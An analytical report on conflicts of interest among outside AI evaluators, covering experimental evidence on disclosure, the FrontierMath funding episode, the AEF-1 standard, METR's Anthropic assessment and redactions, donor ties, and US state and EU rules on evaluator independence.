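Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee were biased. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents and clients knew each other. The bias appeared again. It was smaller among agents who never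 met their clients, but that difference could have been due to chance.

These results suggest that paying an evaluator a flat fee, or nothing at all, may not be enough to keep them neutral. METR's staff take no money from Anthropic, but someone who spends months helping a company understand its own risks may still come to see them as the company does. But the experiments do not show that pay is harmless. Each had only 56 agents, divided among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship. The payments were also only a few dollars from a stranger, which makes them weak evidence about the effect of a contract that an organisation needs to stay open.

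### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest because it takes little effort and lets everyone keep working. It is supposed to let readers discount biased advice, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can also make the advice worse.

Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the experiment, in which 147 students served as either estimators or advisers. Estimators had to estimate the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate answers. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. In one condition, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed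 high, and only one of these two conditions included a note under the suggestion disclosing that incentive.

Advisers also privately recorded their best estimate and earned money if it was accurate. The gap between that estimate and their suggestion measures how much they exaggerated.

| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion (average true value $18.16) | Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate |
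|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High answers, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High answers, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they explored further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate to compensate because they expect readers to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

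Readers generally did not discount enough to offset the extra exaggeration. One reason is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

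Correcting for a disclosed bias is harder for a reader of an AI evaluation. An estimator who knows that the adviser gains from high guesses can at least subtract something from the adviser's number. If a report says that a lab paid for the evaluation, the reader knows the probable direction of the bias but has no figure to adjust.

#### Studies that favour disclosure

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure helped when advisers could build a reputation and readers learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it helped when readers could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

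Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to recognise. Advisers in the first two knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, readers' punishments always fell on advisers who had given bad advice. In Sah's, advisers in the medical setting knew one option was clearly better. The coin-jar advisers had a wide range of plausible values, as do most doctors, so a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug can sincerely believe it is the best one.

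Cain and Banker report no conflicts of interest. Yet Cain has built a career on the finding he defends here, and Davis's definition would count a person's own earlier statements as an interest. Cain and Banker's objection is still good, because anyone can check it against the design of the experiments. It also applies to AI evaluation, where an evaluator who understates a danger can nearly always say that competent people would disagree about it. Disclosure would work better if evaluators received regular feedback, for example from published repeat tests.

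In *Biased Advice*, Robertson repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment and proposed remedies that include second opinions and not telling experts which side hired them. Disclosure did help laypeople when unbiased advisers were also available, presumably because a person who learns that one adviser has a conflict can go to another. For most unreleased AI models, there is no other adviser to consult.

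Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), added reputations to the coin-jar task. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition helps there because the person who relies on the advice also chooses the adviser. AI evaluators compete for labs' approval, so more competition could make them more lenient, as it seems to have done in Gujarat.

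Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises studies of American laws that make drug companies disclose what they pay doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A later federal law hardly changed the average payment, but the money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts. Another study found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may have discouraged the doctors with the weakest financial ties to drug companies without reducing the strongest ties.

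Disclosure is still useful, because a regulator cannot exclude a shareholder it does not know about, and readers will not look for another opinion unless they know they need one. But the experiments show that disclosure is a poor substitute for ending a tie that an evaluator could easily give up.

### Drug trials, bond ratings and company audits

Experiments usually last a few hours or, at most, a couple of years. Observational studies can track real-world payments over longer periods, but they cannot rule out that other differences between the groups explain the results.

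The largest body of such evidence concerns medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of 75 papers for the research network Cochrane, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies scored no worse on standard quality checks, and they did better at keeping participants and staff from knowing who was receiving which treatment.

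Companies may sponsor trials of more promising drugs, which would produce some of this difference without any bias. But a sponsor can also influence a result in ways that quality checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. A lab has similar options when it decides which dangers an evaluator may test for and which findings to include in a system card, so an evaluator that runs every test honestly can still contribute to a misleading account.

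Credit ratings come closer to an experiment, because one agency changed who paid it. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's on average before the switch, then rose until the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from a generous rating.

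This is good evidence that the source of the fee affected the ratings, although it concerns one agency and one change. It does not show that the later ratings were less accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. Duflo and colleagues cite two more recent studies with similar results. One compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other studied ratings of complex debt securities within a single agency. It found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades.

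Research on auditors gives less cause for concern. An auditor that doubts a company can survive the next year must say so in a going-concern opinion, which the company's managers usually dread. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than a thousand financially distressed American companies, using fee disclosures that the SEC had just begun to require. If consulting income made auditors lenient, those who earned more of it should have issued fewer going-concern opinions. The researchers found no significant link between these opinions and either non-audit fees or audit fees. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they valued the extra income.

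That study compared auditors who earned more from a client with auditors who earned less. All of them were paid by the client, so the study could not test whether auditors paid by someone else would have been stricter. Going-concern opinions are also unusually easy to judge in hindsight. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean report, its auditor is embarrassed and investors may sue. An AI evaluator who wrongly clears a model faces less of this pressure, because the danger may never materialise, the lab may have redacted the evidence, and few people have a legal claim against the evaluator.

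### AI evaluators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI evaluators reach different findings depending on who pays or appoints them. The 2026 study of 519 evaluations traced who funded the evaluators but did not compare their findings.

Observational research would struggle to show whether being paid or chosen by a lab biases evaluators, because there are hardly any evaluators who don't depend on labs to compare them with. Kalkar and colleagues point out that labs set the terms both when they commission outside evaluators and when they only give them access. Government institutes depend on the same labs for access. Outside evaluators also often have very short deadlines, so a weak report may reflect haste instead of bias.

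An experiment like Murrie's would be fairly easy to run with AI evaluators. Researchers could give experienced red-teamers the same transcripts, tell half that a lab had commissioned the work and the other half that a regulator had, and ask everyone to rate how serious the failures were. Murrie's team paid its experts at most $400 each, or about $43,000 in all. If the forensic results also hold for AI evaluation, the two groups' ratings should differ most on ambiguous transcripts and least on anything a script can score.

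Such an experiment would not capture evaluators' fear of losing access to a lab's next model, which builds up over years. Measuring that would require a second team, not chosen by the lab, to repeat a random sample of real evaluations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Labs would have to agree to this or be required to by law, and the second team would need the same model version and level of access as the first.

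## The conflict rules AI evaluators have written for themselves

AI evaluators have had to write most of their own conflict rules. Before they agreed on a shared standard, each contract with a lab determined what the public could learn about the evaluator's ties. One such contract kept secret a lab's funding of a prominent mathematics benchmark.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that more than 60 mathematicians had written to test AI models. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support.

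In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see many of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had forbidden it to say so until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

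The mathematicians therefore had no chance to decide whether to help OpenAI. People who read about o3's score did not know that the company had paid for the exam and held many of the answers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The lower score is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the problem set.

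Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be transparent. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and it set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The second change is more reliable, because OpenAI cannot train on solutions it does not have. Under the rule in *Halliburton v Chubb*, an arbitrator who cannot get permission to disclose a tie must turn down the appointment. By that standard, Epoch should have refused the secrecy clause before any mathematician started work.

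### What AEF-1 requires

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that published a common standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and comes with a checklist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

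Some of the people who wrote AEF-1 work for groups that it covers, including Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio (Kalkar and colleagues). This is not unusual, since arbitrators' guidelines also come from a body of lawyers, many of whom work in arbitration. But arbitrators' clients on both sides of a dispute can push for stricter terms. People whom a model might harm have no comparable place in the forum.

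AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must be able to send the model open-ended queries and should ideally see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time to explore, and must control the evaluation's scope and methods and the presentation of the results.

The clause on control requires that the lab "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman quotes it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a critical reading of the standard. The clause does not rule out a fee, since a client can pay a contractor without controlling it. It also sets no threshold for fees like the accountants' 15% limit.

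Another clause requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and numbered questions list what to check. One is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Another covers equity, so an evaluator part-owned by a competitor of the tested lab would have to disclose that stake.

Like the SEC's rule for auditors, AEF-1 therefore combines a broad duty with a list of specific ties. It also carries the risk Munter saw in audit firms, that people will work through the list and forget the broad duty.

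In September 2026, after the heads of several labs had called for embedded evaluation, the AI Evaluator Forum set out further conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum asked that labs not own or govern the organisations they embed, and that these organisations have no "other significant commercial business" with the lab and accept no payment that depends on their findings. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

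Within a month, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Accenture that appears to fail the second condition, because the two firms already did significant business together. The letter has no means of enforcement. It acknowledges that someone still needs to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions, and offers AEF-1 as one example of how to start.

### Donations or fees

METR and Apollo Research have each published rules of their own, and they disagree about whether a lab should pay for its evaluation.

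METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says publicly that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. METR presents independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, so one of METR's clients has endorsed the standard that METR helped to write.

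Apollo charges its clients. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should become a normal industry in which evaluators earn a fair market fee, at least until there are better ways to fund them. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, which stops a lab from adding a reward outside the contract. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a lab from that lab's evaluation.

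Apollo's approach lets readers see who pays and for what. The fee gives Apollo a reason to keep its clients happy, though experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that working for a client can bias people even on a flat fee. METR takes no fee but depends on donors, who may have their own investments, and on free tokens that a lab can withdraw. Neither group publishes what share of its income or computing comes from its largest supporter, so readers cannot apply a test like the accountants' 15% limit to either.

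The two groups apply different kinds of test to individual staff. Apollo's rule on financial interests works like automatic disqualification, although someone at Apollo still has to decide what counts as an interest. METR's policy is closer to the informed observer test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person who has it contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the result if METR published all of this. Bak-Coleman quotes this question in an earlier post and considers it a fair description of independence (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

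METR's question usefully covers friendships and job offers as well as shares. Because the imagined reader knows everything, an evaluator gains nothing by hiding a tie. The question may be stricter than the English legal test, because a person could trust an assessment materially less without concluding that there was a real possibility of bias.

But METR answers the question itself, as English judges did under *Gough* before the courts adopted an outside observer's view. The question also covers only "staff working on the risk assessment", not METR's ties as an organization, such as its tokens, its donors and its need for access.

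Anthropic's definition of independence rules out operational dependence as well as equity and financial dependence. An embedded team such as METR's can hardly be operationally independent while it works on Anthropic's premises, uses Anthropic's computers and needs Anthropic's permission to be there.

### The evaluator who might take a job at Anthropic

METR applied these rules in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, while one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's entry for simultaneous employment was "No". This was correct, because discussing a job is not employment. The employment question therefore missed the talks, but METR disclosed them in the same report, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

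English law would probably have required more than disclosure. In the *Medicaments* case, the Court of Appeal removed a lay judge even though she had disclosed her application for a job at an expert witness's firm. The connection was closer in METR's case, since the possible employer was the company under assessment.

The assessment also relied heavily on judgement. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Someone who hoped to join Anthropic could have influenced which explanation the team found more natural, without falsifying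 anything.

Which answer Anthropic would have preferred is less clear. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two, and a low estimate would have supported that. A high estimate might have impressed investors, as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Australian test in *Ebner* requires an objector to explain how an interest would lead to a wrong decision, and here the explanation would have to cover both possibilities. An objector could still argue that a job candidate wants to seem agreeable to the interviewers, whichever answer they prefer.

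The answer to METR's own reasonable-person question depends largely on what the evaluator did. Few readers would mind if the evaluator checked a few figures, but a reasonable outsider would very likely trust the main estimate less if the evaluator had helped to choose it. Moving that person to other work as soon as the talks began would have been a burden on a small team, but it would have made METR's position easier to defend afterwards.

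### What a lab may remove

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November report. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR used this right to report that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

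Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible, and someone worried about a race between labs might share it. It also applies to nearly all evidence about how a lab improves its models, which was the subject of the assessment.

The publication terms for outside assessments have varied a good deal.

| Terms | What the evaluator could see | What the lab could keep from readers |
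|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | An unredacted internal review and sample data from earlier tests | At the time of publication, METR could not release Anthropic's answers to a checklist of key assumptions |
| The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, as backlist describes it | Internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public evidence | Any non-public evidence that the company did not approve, but with no editorial control |
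| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews and a private version of a risk report | Any non-public information, but METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered |
| The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal of September 2026 | What senior staff doing comparable work can see | Only material that threatens intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time |

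The forum's proposal would have narrowed Anthropic's right, though perhaps not by much. Details of how to train a better model are intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that keeping them from competitors protects public safety. The time limit would make more difference, because training methods become outdated quickly and evidence that is sensitive in November may be harmless a year later.

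METR's right to report redactions has some of the effect of an auditor's qualified opinion, because it lets readers judge how far to rely on the result. In one instance, METR went further. Its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

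METR had read a private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic was less confident than it had been in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An evaluator needed access to the private version to make this criticism, and without a right to publish its own conclusions it might not have been able to share the criticism.

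The disadvantage is that nobody else can check METR's reading of the evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A company's auditor can give investors a one-page opinion because accountants broadly agree on what the opinion means and how to reach it. AI evaluators have no such agreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a few weeks before the report came out. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when labs make few claims that anyone could cleanly verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra also thinks the field cannot develop such methods if everyone has to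 rely on judgements made in private.

Redacting the evidence also makes a conflict of interest matter more. If METR had been able to publish its evidence, a sceptic could have ignored the job talks and examined the data. Instead, readers have to trust the people who saw the evidence, so a tie that might otherwise have been minor becomes a reason to doubt the result.

### Old employers and rival investors

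Bak-Coleman mainly objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. An evaluator can leave a lab on Friday, start testing its models on Monday and truthfully answer "No". Scientific journals usually also ask about earlier ties. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that its models could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his former job.

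The two cases are less alike than they look. Hewitt had contributed to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o and then assessed the same model, which comes close to self-review. But he had worked on persuasion, and the later report was about mental health, so he may not have had to judge his own work. Cunningham had described his move by September 2025, before the period METR's report covered, February and March 2026. American audit rules would probably have let him work on the report, because they bar former employees only from auditing the period of their employment. He should still have disclosed the move, because readers could not otherwise judge whether it mattered.

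Former employees can be biased for or against a lab. In his first post, Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley as an example of the revolving door between labs and evaluators. Hedley once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. But he also led a public campaign in 2025 against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. A lab could reasonably object that an assessor with that history might be biased against it. A look-back period would reveal former employees who might oppose a lab as well as those who might favor it.

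AEF-1's control clause covers only the lab under test, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaching the clause. This seems to be an oversight, because the standard's employment question does include the tested lab's direct competitors.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Minority investors often have none, and OpenAI presumably knew about the investment, since Goodfire had announced it.

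The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology partly restrict people with this kind of tie when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be to let Goodfire's staff explain what they had found inside a model while someone else decided how dangerous the model was.

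### Friends, families and the next invitation

Friendships are harder to cover with a checklist. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would cover a close friendship with someone on a lab's staff, but Bak-Coleman considers the standard too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in a lab to his sister, who works there, and then assesses the lab. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this.

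METR went further than the checklist by disclosing some staff members' social ties to lab employees. Gyges praises its candour but thinks the problem is worse than the disclosure suggests. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges adds that the same applies to managers who control the accountant's career. METR could respond by hiring an accounting firm to review its staff's ties and publish the result.

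That suggestion deserves more attention than the angry post it appeared in. METR's disclosure refers only to "some METR staff", so a reader cannot tell whether those people ran the tests, supervised them or worked on something else. METR has good reasons not to publish a list of its employees' friends and partners, but an outside reviewer could read one in confidence and state whether anyone with a close tie had worked on a particular report. This would also address the weakness in METR's reasonable-person test, since someone outside METR would be applying it.

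Gyges also argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has about 35 employees and no legal powers, while bank supervisors work for the government and banks cannot dismiss them. Bak-Coleman makes a related complaint that AEF-1 does nothing about evaluators' hopes of being invited back.

The complaint about AEF-1 follows from its design. The standard certifies one evaluation at a time, so it can confirm that an evaluator had enough access for that evaluation, but evaluators fear losing access for the next one. Adan and colleagues therefore ask whether an evaluator could test a model aggressively, publish its findings and still carry on when the next model appears. The forum moves in this direction in its September 2026 letter, asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if a lab dislikes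 the findings, but it does not explain who would provide the money.

METR's record offers some evidence that criticizing a developer does not end an evaluator's access. In the May 2026 review that found Anthropic's case inadequate, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and said the survey gave readers little information about the overall level of risk. Anthropic still let METR begin a much larger study in August and embed a team in October.

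This example involves one lab and one evaluator, at a time when Anthropic was publicly promising more outside scrutiny and would have been embarrassed to drop its best-known assessor. A smaller, less well-known group could not count on the same treatment. METR also agreed in November with Anthropic's central claim that the risk was low, so it is not yet known whether METR would keep its access after finding that a model was too dangerous to release.

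### Donors who invested in labs

In his first post, Bak-Coleman argues that the problem starts with the donors. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". According to a heading in his second post, AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

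METR's funding page partly supports his claim. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, the investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round. It also lists Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who joined the same round, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. The page does not mention these investments or show who still holds shares. It also lists donors with no obvious connection to a lab, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

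METR's ban on donations from lab employees seems odd beside this list. It stops a junior Anthropic engineer with a modest shareholding from giving $100 but lets an outside investor with a far larger stake give millions. The ban makes sense as a way to keep labs from passing money to an evaluator through their staff, but it does little about donors who would lose money if a lab's value fell.

Gyges also describes indirect ties between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work, and its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient had funded. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient had also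 funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but concedes that this cannot be proved. METR's page doesn't mention RAND or Coefficient, though METR doesn't claim that the page lists every donor.

The money in this chain matters less than it first appears to. If RAND chose the recipient freely, Coefficient had no say over METR, and its backers could not have used the grant to influence a finding. Suspicion about the grant depends entirely on an understanding between Coefficient and RAND, for which there is no evidence. The marriage is a better reason for concern, as are the several senior people at METR who used to work at Coefficient and may know Karnofsky well.

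Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure, whatever any one person has done. Moving shares to a charity stops the donor from getting richer when the lab succeeds. But if the charity keeps the shares, it has more to give away when the lab's value rises, and the evaluators it supports may benefit. The judges in New Orleans had a similar interest in a fund that paid for their staff but not their own salaries.

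The seriousness of this objection depends on the share of METR's budget involved, as it did with the Ohio mayors whose courts raised money for their towns. METR does not publish the amounts. The objection would be weak if investors in Anthropic supplied 2% of METR's budget and strong if they supplied 40%. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing each large donor's share of its income and asking those donors whether they hold stakes in the labs it assesses.

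The comparison with oil and tobacco goes too far in one respect. Bak-Coleman cites the best-known tobacco example, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose money came from the cigarette maker Philip Morris. METR's donors are mostly outside investors and foundations, and some say they fund this work because they fear what AI could do. Such a donor may want an evaluator to be severe, even with a company whose shares the donor owns. A reader cannot tell whether the fear or the financial interest is stronger, and the evaluator may not know either.

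The forum has answered Bak-Coleman only indirectly. After his first post, people involved in the forum contacted him and pointed to AEF-1. That was a reasonable reply to the charge that evaluators had no rules, but AEF-1's questions concern the evaluator, its staff and the companies, while his post was about the people who fund evaluators.

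## Who appoints and pays evaluators under new laws and proposals

Rules that evaluators have written for themselves bind only those who adopt them. In 2026 several American states passed laws on outside evaluation of AI, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. Nearly all of these measures require the evaluator to be independent, but most let the lab choose and pay the evaluator.

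### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This goes further than earlier laws in California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year and make frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum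 first penalty is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue for the preceding year.

Kalkar and colleagues quote the bill as requiring a "competent" auditor who is "financially independent" of the developer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in common beyond the fee, and that the fee may not depend on the results. That rules out shares and success bonuses. It might also rule out Accenture as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois, because the two firms have other contracts. The attorney general or a court may have to decide whether such contracts, or free tokens like METR's, count as a financial interest, or whether only ownership does.

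Financial independence does not cover a friendship, a past job or talks about a future job. It also lets the developer change auditors every year.

Another weakness is that the auditor measures the company against the company's own standard. The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. Even an auditor with no ties to a developer could truthfully pass it when its framework promises very little.

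### Licensing the evaluators

Other American measures govern who may act as an official evaluator. Several use the term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed body that assesses AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues summarised their status in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it provides | Who must use an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Nobody |
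| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | The duty to register falls on auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot in which the state approves up to five organisations | Nobody |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | The attorney general licenses organisations that are independent of the AI industry | Nobody |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The Department of Commerce licenses organisations | Very large developers, every six months |
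| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation licenses organisations | Developers of frontier models, every six months |

The FRONTIER AI Act and the Ohio bill will lapse unless legislators pass them before the current sessions end around the new year. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

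None of these short phrases specifies how much dependence is too much. California's agency will have to decide whether a group that relies on a lab's free computing has shown enough independence to be designated. Ohio's wording is broader because it covers ties to the whole industry, and the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence. A strict reading of Ohio's wording would exclude Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested, and perhaps every evaluator that accepts tokens.

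Licensing evaluators does not stop companies from shopping around among them. The credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were officially designated by the US government, and a bank that could not get the grade it wanted from one agency went to another. Connecticut's pilot gives companies a similar reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case.

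The Great American AI Act draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they commit wilful misconduct. Fear of lawsuits may help keep financial auditors honest, and the draft would remove that fear for evaluators who are careless or slightly too generous. Small evaluators need some protection, because a lab could threaten a ruinous lawsuit over an unfavourable report. A narrower immunity could block suits by the lab but still allow suits by people harmed after relying on the report.

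The draft would also override some state AI laws. If these included Illinois's audit requirement, a licence from the federal centre would replace a rule that at least bans other financial interests.

### Europe: detailed rules for the wrong systems

The EU's AI Act has stricter wording than any of the American laws, but that wording applies to a different kind of product. Some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric ones, need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Under Article 31, the body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using such systems, or do consultancy that could compromise their judgement.

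Article 31 covers competitors, which AEF-1's clause on control omits. It also lets a notified body use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations, which the engineering standard for Type A inspectors does not allow. But its term "operator" means a company that makes, supplies or deploys the system, so a donor with shares in the provider would probably fall outside the rule.

The provider may usually choose any notified body, and pays for the assessment. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead. These rules have applied to notified bodies since August 2025. They do not require a notified body to assess a general-purpose model before a lab releases it.

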